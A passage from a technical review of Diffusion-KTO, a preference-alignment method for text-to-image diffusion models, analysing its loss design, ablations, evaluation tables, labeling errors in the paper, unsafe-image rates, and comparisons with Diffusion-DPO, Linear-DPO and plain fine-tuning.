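Training draws each liked image about 11.6 times as often as each disliked one. In the 80,000 draws of the main run, each liked image had about a 24% chance of being drawn at least once, and each disliked image had about a 2% chance.

Drawing images uniformly and setting $\lambda_D = 11.6$ would give the same update on average, but with more noise, because a batch of eight would contain only about two liked images, each with a very large weight. With 80% liked draws, the noise comes from the disliked images instead, since about one batch in six contains none.

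Li and colleagues motivate the liked share with expected utility theory, in which a person weights each outcome by how likely they think it is. Because the only information about each image is its label, Li and colleagues let this belief depend only on the label. The argument justifies having a setting $\gamma$ but doesn't determine its value, which they set to 0.8 by experiment.

A little algebra shows what the liked share does at the start of training, when every reward is zero and every image has the same slope. Let $G_D$ and $G_U$ be the average gradients of the denoising error on liked and disliked images. The gradient of the loss is then proportional to

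$$\gamma\, G_D - (1-\gamma)\, G_U \;=\; (2\gamma-1)\,\frac{G_D+G_U}{2} \;+\; \frac{G_D-G_U}{2}$$

The liked share $\gamma$ does not affect the last term, which is the difference between liked and disliked images. It only sets how much ordinary denoising training is added to that term. At $\gamma = 0.5$, none is added. At 0.8, the model also trains to denoise both kinds of image, at 60% of full strength. At 0.2, it also trains to get *worse* at denoising both kinds.

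Many Pick-a-Pic images come from models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so even a disliked image may be better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 would make from the same prompt. A high ratio of liked to disliked lets the model learn from the general quality of these images while it learns what people prefer. This may be why Diffusion-KTO favors a higher ratio than KTO does.

### The slope of the utility curve

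Within a class, the slope of the utility curve determines how much an image counts. Write $x$ for the input to the curve, which is the reward minus the reference point, with the sign reversed for a disliked image. A positive $x$ means that the model has moved in the desired direction on this image, and a negative $x$ means that it has moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues compared three curves, which have these slopes:

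| Curve $U(x)$ | Name in the Diffusion-KTO paper | Slope at $x=-4$ | Slope at $x=0$ | Slope at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\sigma(x)$ | Loss-averse | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| $\sigma(x)$ | Kahneman-Tversky | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| $-\log\sigma(-x)$ | Risk-seeking | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 |

The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so doubling a curve's slope everywhere has little effect. Training depends more on how the slope at one image compares with the slope at another.

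With $\log\sigma(x)$, the curve in Diffusion-DPO, an image that the model gets badly wrong counts about twice as much as a new one, and an image that it has learned well counts for almost nothing. With $-\log\sigma(-x)$, the images it has learned well count most, and those it gets badly wrong count for almost nothing. For liked images, this approaches plain fine-tuning at full strength, but for disliked images, the push to make the model worse at them never fades. Li and colleagues chose $-\log\sigma(-x)$ because the exponential, the usual example of a risk-seeking function, grows too fast to train with.

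The sigmoid reduces the weight of both extremes by a factor of 14. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it more robust to noisy and contradictory labels. The labels they derived from Pick-a-Pic include many of each kind, since a good picture can be labeled disliked after losing a single comparison.

They call any concave function loss-averse, including the first curve, $\log\sigma(x)$. In prospect theory, loss aversion usually means that the curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat curvature separately, as *risk aversion*. A test of loss aversion would keep the shape of the sigmoid but make it steeper for negative $x$ than for positive $x$. None of the three curves does this, so a poor result for $\log\sigma(x)$ is little evidence about whether loss aversion helps.

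### A test in two dimensions

Li and colleagues illustrated the curves with a small diffusion model whose outputs are points on a plane. They trained it on points centered at (0.5, 0.8) with a variance of 0.04. They then fine-tuned it with liked points centered at (0.3, 0.8) and disliked points centered at (0.3, 0.6), both with a variance of 0.01, and drew 3,500 points from each resulting model.

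With the risk-seeking curve, the model behaved much like one fine-tuned only on the liked points. It moved to the liked region but still produced some points in the disliked one. Diffusion-DPO avoided losses so strongly that its model produced points outside the liked distribution. Li and colleagues judged that Diffusion-KTO with the sigmoid gave a good balance.

They also measured how often a generated point was more probable under the liked distribution than under the disliked one. Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO both scored above 90%. This measure is weak because the two distributions differ only in height. A point counts as correct whenever it lies above 0.7, however far to the left or right it is. A model that copied the liked distribution exactly would score only 84%, so both models must have placed their points higher than the liked data or bunched them more tightly.

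The setup also favors methods that imitate liked examples over methods that compare liked and disliked ones. Both groups have the same horizontal center, so comparing them gives no information about horizontal position. Diffusion-DPO is therefore pushed to move its points up, but not to move them left from 0.5 to 0.3, where the liked points are. Fine-tuning on the liked points moves the model left, and so does Diffusion-KTO if it draws mostly liked points. Diffusion-DPO would probably have missed the liked region with any curve, so the experiment doesn't show that its concave curve caused the failure.

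### The ablations

For images, Li and colleagues ran ablations that each varied one setting of Diffusion-KTO. They compared the versions by average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, which they say number 3,500.

| Setting | Values tried | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for a liked image | Won every comparison; won at least one | Won at least one |
| Liked share $\gamma$ | 20%, 50%, 80%, 100% | 80% |
| Utility curve | $\log\sigma(x)$, $\sigma(x)$, $-\log\sigma(-x)$ | $\sigma(x)$ |
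| $\beta$ | 2000, 3000, 4000, 5000 | 5000 |

The paper's chart marks one liked share as having diverged. This is most likely 20%, because by the algebra above, that setting trains the model against denoising in general. A share of 100% is close to plain fine-tuning on liked images, so its lower score suggests that the disliked images help.

The score kept rising as $\beta$ grew, though by less each time, and was highest at the largest value tried. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the optimum is around 5000, but they didn't test anything higher, so the best value could be larger.

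The comparison of curves may also depend on $\beta$. For inputs near zero, all three curves are almost straight, so they train the model in nearly the same way. They differ noticeably only when $\beta$ times the step reward is 1 or more. At a much lower $\beta$, the choice of curve might make no measurable difference, and at a higher $\beta$ the ranking could change.

All of these conclusions rest on small differences in average PickScore. The charts run from 21.0 to 21.4, so the usable settings differ by at most 0.4 points. Elsewhere Li and colleagues give a margin of error of about 0.05 for an average over 2,500 images, but this doesn't include variation between training runs, which can be larger. A different group, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), varied the corresponding setting of a pairwise method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Linear-DPO*. On the same scale, the average PickScore was 21.64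 at a setting of 250, 21.41 at 500, 21.57 at 1,000 and 21.43 at 2,000. The scores fall, rise and fall again instead of declining smoothly on either side of an optimum, so part of the variation is probably noise. They span 0.23 points, slightly more than half the range of the Diffusion-KTO charts.

PickScore is also a narrow basis for choosing settings, because it is the judge most closely tied to Pick-a-Pic. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) avoids a related problem by never testing a model with the judge that selected its training examples.

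Other metrics could have ranked the settings differently. When Li and colleagues scored their finished model by style, photographs had the highest PickScore of the four styles (21.76) but the lowest ImageReward (0.47), while concept art had the lowest PickScore (21.01) and the highest ImageReward (0.80). The PickScore gap between these two styles is larger than the range of the ablation charts, so a setting could get the highest average by improving one style while making another worse, and the average wouldn't show it.

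### How disliked images can damage the model

Training on a liked image has a natural end because it lowers a squared error, which cannot fall below zero. Training that raises the error on disliked images can continue indefinitely, since the error has no upper limit. It also gives the network no target, because the network can raise the error by predicting any wrong noise, and most wrong predictions lead to broken pictures rather than better ones.

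Reversing the denoising update for disliked images makes the error on them grow faster and faster. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the predicted noise is $2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)$, which is proportional to the error itself. If an optimizer moved the prediction directly with a step size of 0.01, each reversed step would multiply the distance from the true noise by 1.02. After 35 steps the distance would have doubled and the squared error would have quadrupled. A real network also uses the same weights for every image, and noisy versions of a liked and a disliked image can look much alike, so making its predictions worse for disliked images often makes them worse for liked ones.

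In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 with the pairwise Diffusion-DPO loss and tracked the error on preferred and rejected images separately. Training widened the gap between the two errors, as the loss is designed to do, but both errors rose. In longer runs, PickScore and HPS v2 first improved and then leveled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts.

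Their remedy is to shrink the part of the update that comes from the rejected image. Let $L^w$ and $L^l$ be the errors on the preferred and the rejected image, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ a factor on the rejected image's gradient. For a small step, the error on the preferred image changes by approximately

$$\Delta L^w \approx -\eta\left(\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\nabla L^w\!\cdot\nabla L^l\right)$$

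If the two gradients point in opposite or unrelated directions, the dot product is zero or negative, and pushing away the rejected image does no harm to the preferred one. If they point in similar directions, the error on the preferred image stays level or falls only when

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2}{\nabla L^w\!\cdot\nabla L^l}$$

Suppose the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.8. If the gradients are equally long, the limit on $\lambda$ is 1.25, so an ordinary update with $\lambda = 1$ is safe. If the rejected image's gradient is twice as long, the limit drops to 0.63, and the ordinary update increases the error on the preferred image. Gradients grow with the error, so each update that increases the error on the rejected image tends to lower the limit for the next one.

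Computing this limit exactly is slow, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the predicted noise instead of the weights. They multiply the result by a safety factor, which is 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and never let $\lambda$ exceed 1. The exact version gave almost the same scores but took 72% longer per step. They also tried holding $\lambda$ constant throughout training. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 prompts, with PickScore divided by 100:

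| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 |
| With a constant reduction | 0.2158 | 0.2803 |
| With the adaptive reduction | 0.2174 | 0.2827 |

The adaptive version raised ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. The gains on the larger Stable Diffusion XL were much smaller, with PickScore rising from 0.2288 to 0.2308. The constant reduction is the most relevant result for Diffusion-KTO because it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Drawing disliked images only 20% of the time is also a constant reduction, so it probably protects the model in much the same way.

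### How far the sigmoid limits the damage

Diffusion-KTO has a second safeguard, because its sigmoid flattens. In the earlier worked example, this nearly stops the push on a disliked image once its error has risen by about 1%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that extreme examples stop counting by assuming that the gradient of the log-probability is bounded, but the gradient of a squared error is not. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the predicted noise grows only as the square root of that error, while the slope of the sigmoid shrinks exponentially, so their product still tends to zero. The gradient with respect to the network's weights also tends to zero, unless the predicted noise becomes more sensitive to the weights as fast as that product shrinks.

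In Diffusion-DPO, the concave curve also flattens, but its input is the difference between two rewards. Suppose the error on the preferred image has risen from 0.1000 to 0.1050 and the error on the rejected image from 0.1000 to 0.1052. Both are about 5% worse, but the step rewards differ by only 0.0002. $\beta$ turns that difference into an input of 1, so the pair still pushes with more than half its initial strength. In Diffusion-KTO, the inputs would be $-25$ for the liked image and 26 for the disliked one. The sigmoid is flat at both values, so the disliked image would have stopped damaging the model long before its error rose this far.

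However, the liked image would also have stopped counting, because the sigmoid gives an image the same low weight whether its label is wrong or training has damaged the model. If errors rise together on all images, the liked ones can no longer bring them down, and the clamp keeps the reference point from correcting for this. On single images, the curve $\log\sigma(x)$ would be safer. It also flattens for disliked images that the model has pushed away, but for liked images whose errors have grown large, its gradient rises to about twice its starting value.

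The protection is also uneven across noise levels. It takes effect once the error has risen by a fixed *absolute* amount, about 0.001 in these examples. Errors are much smaller at high noise, so the same rise may be a large fraction of the total. A disliked image can therefore do proportionally more harm at these levels, where the model decides the layout of a picture.

Fu and colleagues tracked the two errors for three pairwise methods but not for Diffusion-KTO, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that in language models, the rewards of liked and disliked outputs both fall when KTO's learning rate is too high, even though the loss uses the same sigmoid. The sigmoid's flattening limits how strongly each example affects the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model gets better at the liked examples.

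### The case for longer training on each pair

*Linear-DPO* raises the opposite objection, that losses of this kind stop improving the model too early. A language model needs to make the preferred text more probable than the rejected one, so further training on a pair adds little once the gap is wide. An image generator learns by regression, and its pictures improve through many small corrections to fine details. A picture that the model already ranks correctly may still have a badly drawn hand. If the loss fades as soon as the ranking is right, training appears to have converged while the details remain poor, which the paper calls "pseudo-convergence".

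The paper starts from the gradient of Diffusion-DPO, which is ordinary denoising training on the preferred image minus the same on the rejected one, multiplied by a weight. That weight is a sigmoid of how badly the model ranks the pair. Linear-DPO replaces it with a straight line that has a floor and a ceiling. With $m$ for the scaled margin by which the model favors the preferred image, the weight is

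$$0.5 - 0.2\,m, \quad \text{kept between } 0.01 \text{ and } 1$$

It also moves the reference model slowly toward the trained one. After each update, the new reference weights are 99.5% of the old reference weights plus 0.5% of the trained model's. This keeps the rewards small, so fewer pairs reach the flat part of the curve.

The line persists less than the argument implies. The table gives each example's weight as a percentage of its weight at $m = 0$. For Diffusion-KTO, $m$ is the input to the sigmoid for a single image.

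| Method | $m=-3$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 191% | 54% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 18% | 79% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| Linear-DPO | 200% | 60% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

At a margin of 3, the linear weight has fallen to its floor and is lower than the other two, so most of the difference in practice must come from the scaling. Linear-DPO multiplies the errors by 250 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with about 2,500 in the Diffusion-DPO setup it criticizes. A pair with a margin of 3 in Diffusion-DPO therefore has a margin of only 0.3 in Linear-DPO, where the weight is still 88% of its starting value.

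This conflicts with Diffusion-KTO's $\beta$ ablation, in which a curve that flattens faster gave better scores. The two experiments differ in several other ways, including the form of the data, the reference model and the learning rate, which is 50 times higher in Linear-DPO. Diffusion-KTO's training run was also short, and most images came up only once, so earlier updates on those images could not have flattened the curve for them. Pseudo-convergence is a greater concern in long runs that return to the same images.

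Li, Xu and colleagues also tested the three curves from the Diffusion-KTO paper, and again the sigmoid had a higher PickScore than the other two. This does not replicate the Diffusion-KTO result, though they describe it as consistent, because the two methods use the sigmoid differently. In Diffusion-KTO, training maximizes the sigmoid, and its bell-shaped slope is the weight on each image. In Linear-DPO, the sigmoid itself is the weight, so the sigmoid version is the usual Diffusion-DPO loss apart from a constant factor and slight rescaling. For the same reason, the winning linear weight, which falls almost to zero, is not the straight-line utility that ruined a language model's reasoning score in the KTO tests.

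Linear-DPO did better overall than Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO. On 400 HPS v2 test prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, its average PickScore was 0.2213, compared with 0.2170 for Diffusion-KTO and 0.2144 for Diffusion-DPO, and its average ImageReward was 0.85, compared with 0.70 and 0.29. It also did better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, where the newer HPS v3 scored its images higher for 64% of 2,532 prompts. These comparisons test the whole recipe, so some of the gain could come from the moving reference model alone. Raising the floor, which is the minimum weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, made the results worse.

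Linear-DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks worst, whereas Diffusion-KTO gives little weight to its worst examples. Linear-DPO's weighting may suit direct comparisons better than labels based on one lost comparison, which are more likely to be wrong. Neither group trained on individually labelled images with a linear weight, so it is unknown whether Diffusion-KTO would benefit from one.

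## The original comparison with Diffusion-DPO

The first support for the claim that single labels can do better than comparisons came from tests by Li and colleagues. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 with Diffusion-KTO, then had people and the five automatic judges compare the resulting model's images with those of other models, including Diffusion-DPO. The April 2024 preprint of their paper and the later NeurIPS version differ on the hardware, the win rates and which judge produced which column of results.

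### Training and baselines

The NeurIPS version describes a small training run on four NVIDIA A6000 cards. Each card held two images, and the learning rate rose to $10^{-7}$ over the first 1,000 of 10,000 updates. That gives the 80,000 image draws mentioned earlier if the program updated the weights after every pass. Adding up gradients over several passes before each update would raise the number, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. The preprint lists 16 A100 cards, also with two images each and 10,000 updates, which makes 320,000 draws. Adding up gradients over four passes on the four A6000 cards would give the same batch size, so the two versions may describe equivalent runs or different ones.

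The other models came from several places:

| Model | What it learned from | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Liked images | Li and colleagues |
| Conditional SFT | Liked and disliked images, marked in the prompt | Li and colleagues |
| D3PO | Comparisons | Li and colleagues, with the official code |
| AlignProp | Scores from a reward model | Its inventors (released model) |
| Diffusion-DPO | Comparisons | Its inventors (released model) |

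AlignProp passes the gradient of a reward model's score back through the denoising steps. Its released model scored worse than the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore (19.1 against 20.4) and on CLIP, so it is a weak baseline, and Diffusion-KTO's 96.6% win rate over it on PickScore means little. D3PO's average PickScore was almost the same as the original model's, so beating D3PO was about as hard as beating the original model.

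The comparison uses the released Diffusion-DPO model, whose developers chose its settings, so careless retraining by a rival team can't explain a poor result. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models also differ in batch size, learning rate and amount of training.

The choice of settings may also have favored Diffusion-KTO. Li and colleagues picked its liked share, utility curve and $\beta$ by average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, then used the same prompts as one of their three test sets and drew the human study's prompts from them. The charts for those choices span 0.4 points of PickScore. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the finished model leads Diffusion-DPO by only 0.12 points (20.91 against 20.79), so the settings could matter as much as the method.

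### The human study

Li and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from HPS v2, 25 each for animation, concept art, painting and photography. They avoided Pick-a-Pic prompts because some were suggestive or otherwise inappropriate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a prompt and two images side by side, in random order and without the names of the methods. They had to choose the image they preferred, with no option for a tie. The instructions suggested criteria such as detail, art quality, fit to the prompt and the absence of extra limbs.

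The study collected 300 responses across three comparisons, most likely 100 per comparison, or one per prompt. The intervals below assume this and treat the responses as independent.

| Diffusion-KTO against | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75% | 67% to 83% |
| SFT on liked images | 72% | 63% to 81% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 69% | 60% to 78% |

All three intervals lie well above 50%, so people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images on prompts of this kind. The sample is too small to tell by how much or to rank the three opponents, since a difference of 6 points between two samples of 100 could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of workers, and if a few people supplied most of the answers, the intervals should be wider. With only one response per prompt, we also can't measure how often two people would agree.

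The preprint already contained the figures of 75% and 69%, but its automatic win rates were different. On the HPS v2 prompts, for example, Diffusion-KTO's win rate against the original model, as scored by the aesthetics predictor, was 70.0% in the preprint and 76.2% in the NeurIPS version. That change is too large to come from sampling a few thousand prompts, so either the model or the evaluation changed. The network file on Hugging Face's *diffusion-kto* page, which hosts the released model, also changed some months after the first upload.

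A new human study with 100 responses per comparison would have had less than a 1% chance of reproducing both percentages exactly, even if people's preferences had stayed the same. Li and colleagues therefore probably kept these two results from the preprint and added the comparison with SFT. If they retrained the model after the preprint, the main human result against Diffusion-DPO comes from an earlier model than the automatic results reported beside it.

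### The automatic judges

Each method generated five images per prompt. Each judge scored the images, and the method with the higher median score won the prompt. The table gives Diffusion-KTO's win rates over Diffusion-DPO, with the headings from the NeurIPS version. PartiPrompts is a general test set of about 1,600 prompts.

| Prompts | Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
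| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 74.2% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| HPS v2 | 63.9% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| PartiPrompts | 66.2% | 52.7% | 56.4% | 49.6% | 46.1% |

Diffusion-KTO clearly leads on aesthetics and ImageReward for all three sets of prompts, and on PickScore for two of them. The models are about level on CLIP and HPS v2, with Diffusion-DPO slightly ahead in some comparisons. Diffusion-KTO's lead on PickScore and ImageReward is smallest on PartiPrompts, which are the least like the training prompts. In the preprint, Diffusion-DPO was ahead on PickScore for PartiPrompts, with a win rate of 48.3% for Diffusion-KTO.

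The published margins of error for the Pick-a-Pic results, about 2 points, are too narrow. Li and colleagues calculated them as if the 2,500 images per method gave 2,500 separate comparisons, but taking medians leaves only one comparison for each of the 500 prompts. The win rates on this prompt set show this, since they are all multiples of 0.2%, or one comparison out of 500. The correct margin is about 4 points, so the results of 53.2% and 51.6% are indistinguishable from a tie.

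Taking medians also makes a small advantage look larger, because the median score of five random images varies much less than the score of one. If a method would win 60% of single-image comparisons on every prompt, and scores are normally distributed, its medians would win about 68%. The published figures therefore overstate how often Diffusion-KTO would produce the better image if a user generated one with each model.

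The near-tie on CLIP suggests that Diffusion-KTO improves the look of an image more than its match to the prompt, at least relative to Diffusion-DPO. Li and colleagues show four failures of their model, three of which are failures to follow the prompt. A coral reef appears at the surface of the sea instead of below it, the words "Wish you were here" are misspelled, and a group of Pokémon is missing. In the fourth, a dragon's body merges with the rock beneath it.

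The average scores also allow a comparison with plain fine-tuning. On Pick-a-Pic prompts they were as follows, with the ImageReward scores under their correct name (the paper prints them under "HPS v2", as explained below):

| Model | Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.28 | 20.39 | 0.10 |
| SFT on liked images | 5.50 | 20.66 | 0.49 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.38 | 20.79 | 0.29 |
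| Diffusion-KTO | 5.53 | 20.91 | 0.62 |

Training on the liked images alone (SFT) produced 89% of Diffusion-KTO's gain in aesthetics, 74% of its gain in ImageReward and 53% of its gain in PickScore. SFT also beat Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics and ImageReward, the two metrics on which Diffusion-KTO had its largest leads over Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Much of Diffusion-KTO's lead over Diffusion-DPO may therefore come from training heavily on liked images rather than from the KTO loss. Conditional SFT came even closer to Diffusion-KTO and tied with it on aesthetics, where Diffusion-KTO's win rate was 50.6%.

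### The ImageReward and HPS v2 columns

The main text of the NeurIPS version claims a significant win over Diffusion-DPO on HPS v2. The table beside it gives 51.6% for HPS v2 and puts the large win, 78.4%, under ImageReward. In the preprint, the headings are reversed, with 74.2% under HPS v2 and 49.2% under ImageReward. At least one version must have the wrong headings.

The column headings for the average scores are also swapped. Across the seven models, the column headed ImageReward runs from 0.278 to 0.342 and the column headed HPS v2 from 0.102 to 0.623. In the paper's breakdown by style, ImageReward has the wider range, from 0.47 to 0.80, while HPS v2 runs from 0.33 to 0.37, so the second column must be ImageReward.

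Other groups' scores fit this reading. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues measured ImageReward averages of 0.17 and 0.62 but HPS v2 averages of 0.27 to 0.28. *Linear-DPO* reports average ImageReward scores of 0.29 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.70 for Diffusion-KTO on a different set of prompts, not far from the 0.293 and 0.623 in the column headed HPS v2.

If the win rates had the same swap, the main text would be right and Diffusion-KTO would have no lead on ImageReward. But the win rates and the averages contradict each other. For Pick-a-Pic prompts, the table below lists how far Diffusion-KTO's average is above each opponent's, next to its win rate. It pairs each column of averages with the win rates under the *other* heading.

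| Opponent | Lead in average headed "HPS v2" | Win rate headed "ImageReward" | Lead in average headed "ImageReward" | Win rate headed "HPS v2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.521 | 87.2% | 0.009 | 62.0% |
| D3PO | 0.480 | 71.6% | 0.009 | 55.6% |
| AlignProp | 0.428 | 84.4% | 0.064 | 90.2% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.330 | 78.4% | 0.003 | 51.6% |
| SFT | 0.138 | 64.8% | 0.006 | 54.6% |
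| Conditional SFT | 0.135 | 65.2% | 0.007 | 60.4% |

The averages headed ImageReward match the win rates headed HPS v2, and vice versa. AlignProp trails Diffusion-KTO by seven times as much as any other model does in the averages headed ImageReward, and it is by far the easiest opponent only in the win rates headed HPS v2. Diffusion-DPO has the smallest gap in those averages, and Diffusion-KTO's win rate in that column is lowest against it. In the other pair, the two SFT models are the closest rivals on both measures. So the headings are wrong in the table of averages and probably right in the NeurIPS win-rate tables. The sentence about HPS v2 looks like a leftover from the preprint. The preprint's abstract also names ImageReward as a metric on which Diffusion-KTO beats Diffusion-DPO, which contradicts the headings of its table.

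The HPS v2 results are still a problem. Kang and colleagues compared the released Diffusion-KTO model with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same prompts and found win rates of 78.9% on ImageReward and 85.8% on HPS v2. The ImageReward figure is compatible with the paper's 87.2%, because medians exaggerate a lead, but the HPS v2 figure is far above the paper's 62.0%.

Even with the averages correctly labeled, the paper's HPS v2 scores look more like CLIP scores. They are too high, at around 0.34 compared with the 0.27 to 0.28 that Fu and colleagues found, and they rise and fall with the CLIP averages from model to model. HPS v2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so the evaluation program may have loaded the original CLIP weights instead of the fine-tuned ones, though nothing in the paper confirms this. If so, the HPS v2 column is a second measure of fit to the prompt, and the main text's claim of a win on HPS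 v2 could be true even though the paper's table doesn't support it.

### Stable Diffusion 2.1

The NeurIPS version adds a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, for which Li and colleagues trained both methods. They kept Diffusion-KTO's settings from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained Diffusion-DPO with its official code. The table gives Diffusion-KTO's win rates. The doubt about the HPS v2 column also applies here.

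| Prompts | Opponent | Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | Original model | 71.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 67.4% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| HPS v2 | Original model | 72.2% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 51.6% | 50.1% |
| HPS v2 | Diffusion-DPO | 65.8% | 71.4% | 67.3% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| PartiPrompts | Original model | 69.2% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
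| PartiPrompts | Diffusion-DPO | 66.0% | 61.2% | 63.1% | 49.2% | 44.7% |

The results follow the same pattern as on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with clear wins on the first three judges and none on CLIP. On HPS v2, Diffusion-DPO wins on all three sets of prompts by more than chance would explain. The settings came from another model, which if anything put Diffusion-KTO at a disadvantage.

However, the retrained Diffusion-DPO seems to have been a weak baseline. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO's PickScore win rate was 85.2% against the original model and 61.8% against Diffusion-DPO, so Diffusion-DPO had closed much of the gap between the original model and Diffusion-KTO. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two figures were 70.0% and 67.4%. Diffusion-DPO therefore hardly improved on the original model as measured by PickScore, even though PickScore is the scoring model closest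 to its training data. Either Stable Diffusion 2.1 responds poorly to Diffusion-DPO, or this training run was too short or badly tuned. The paper gives no settings for the run that would help to decide which. Retraining the baseline removed one source of unfairness but may have added another, and no human study checked the result.

### Unsafe images

Pick-a-Pic contains some sexual and other unsafe images, so Li and colleagues tested whether training on it makes a model produce more of them. They ran a CLIP-based safety checker on images generated from two sets of prompts. The table gives the share that the checker marked as unsafe.

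| Model | Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts | HPS v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The Diffusion-KTO paper calls the increase marginal and attributes it to the dataset, since Diffusion-DPO learned from the same preferences and shows a similar rise. Diffusion-KTO produced 23% more unsafe images on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 30% more on HPS v2 prompts. The paper doesn't give the number of images checked. If it was 2,500 per model, a difference as large as 4.4% versus 5.4% would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the difference between the two trained models would be indistinguishable from chance.

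The explanation is plausible, because the loss doesn't account for safety. If users chose a suggestive image over a tamer one, the suggestive image is labeled as liked and the model learns to produce more like it. Li and colleagues add that their method works with any dataset of single labels, so a trainer could use a safer one. They did not train on a filtered version of Pick-a-Pic, which would have shown directly whether the increase comes from the data.

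## Tests by other groups and the plain fine-tuning control

In later papers, the released Diffusion-KTO model consistently beats the released Diffusion-DPO model on Stable Diffusion 1.5. There is little evidence in these papers that it beats SFT on liked images, which needs neither disliked images nor a reference model. Both findings come from automatic judges, and most of the evidence comes from one set of Diffusion-KTO weights, because other groups usually downloaded the released model instead of training their own.

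### Win rates over the original model

Kang and colleagues ran the fullest test. They measured win rates over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three sets of prompts, using the same random seed for both models' images. They tested the released models, then trained their own models with both methods and an SFT baseline. The "additions" in the table are their updates to the reference model and their corrections for noise level. Each figure is an average over the five judges.

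| Model | Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts | PartiPrompts | HPS v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Diffusion-DPO | 67.1% | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| Released Diffusion-KTO | 76.5% | 72.7% | 77.2% |
| SFT on winning images | 76.8% | 72.3% | 77.7% |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 69.4% | 64.9% | 70.5% |
| Diffusion-KTO, retrained | 74.2% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO with additions | 75.3% | 70.3% | 75.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO with additions | 78.8% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

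The released Diffusion-KTO model leads the released Diffusion-DPO model by 9 to 10 points on every set of prompts. SFT is level with Diffusion-KTO, with differences of half a point or less in either direction. The separate judges on Pick-a-Pic prompts show where the tie comes from:

| Judge | Released Diffusion-DPO | Released Diffusion-KTO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 77.8% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
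| HPS v2 | 69.3% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| CLIP | 56.9% | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Aesthetics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 82.4% |

SFT ties with Diffusion-KTO only because of the aesthetics predictor, the one scoring model that doesn't take the prompt as input. Diffusion-KTO does slightly better on the other four, with an average lead over SFT of 1.0 point on Pick-a-Pic prompts, 1.6 on PartiPrompts and 0.1 on HPS v2 prompts. Each Pick-a-Pic figure comes from 2,500 images from 500 prompts, so its margin of error is roughly 1.5 to 2 points even if we treat every image as independent. Any advantage Diffusion-KTO has over SFT here is too small for this test to establish.

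Li and colleagues found a clearer gap on Pick-a-Pic prompts, where SFT produced 53% of Diffusion-KTO's gain in PickScore and 74% of its gain in ImageReward. Kang and colleagues' scores give 107% and 97% by the same calculation. They used the released Diffusion-KTO model, so the most likely explanation is that they trained a better SFT baseline.

Their SFT baseline may have been better for two reasons. The first is the amount of training. They list 1,000 updates with batches of 2,048 for every method except Diffusion-KTO, and if that includes SFT, the baseline was trained on about two million images. Li and colleagues describe their own Diffusion-KTO run in two ways, one giving 80,000 images and the other 320,000. The second is the number of wins. If the SFT program draws a random pair and keeps the winner, it will draw an image with ten wins ten times as often as an image with one, whereas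 Diffusion-KTO's labels treat the two images alike. The tie therefore shows that a well-trained SFT model reaches the same scores, but not that a model learns as much from each image with SFT.

### Retraining Diffusion-KTO

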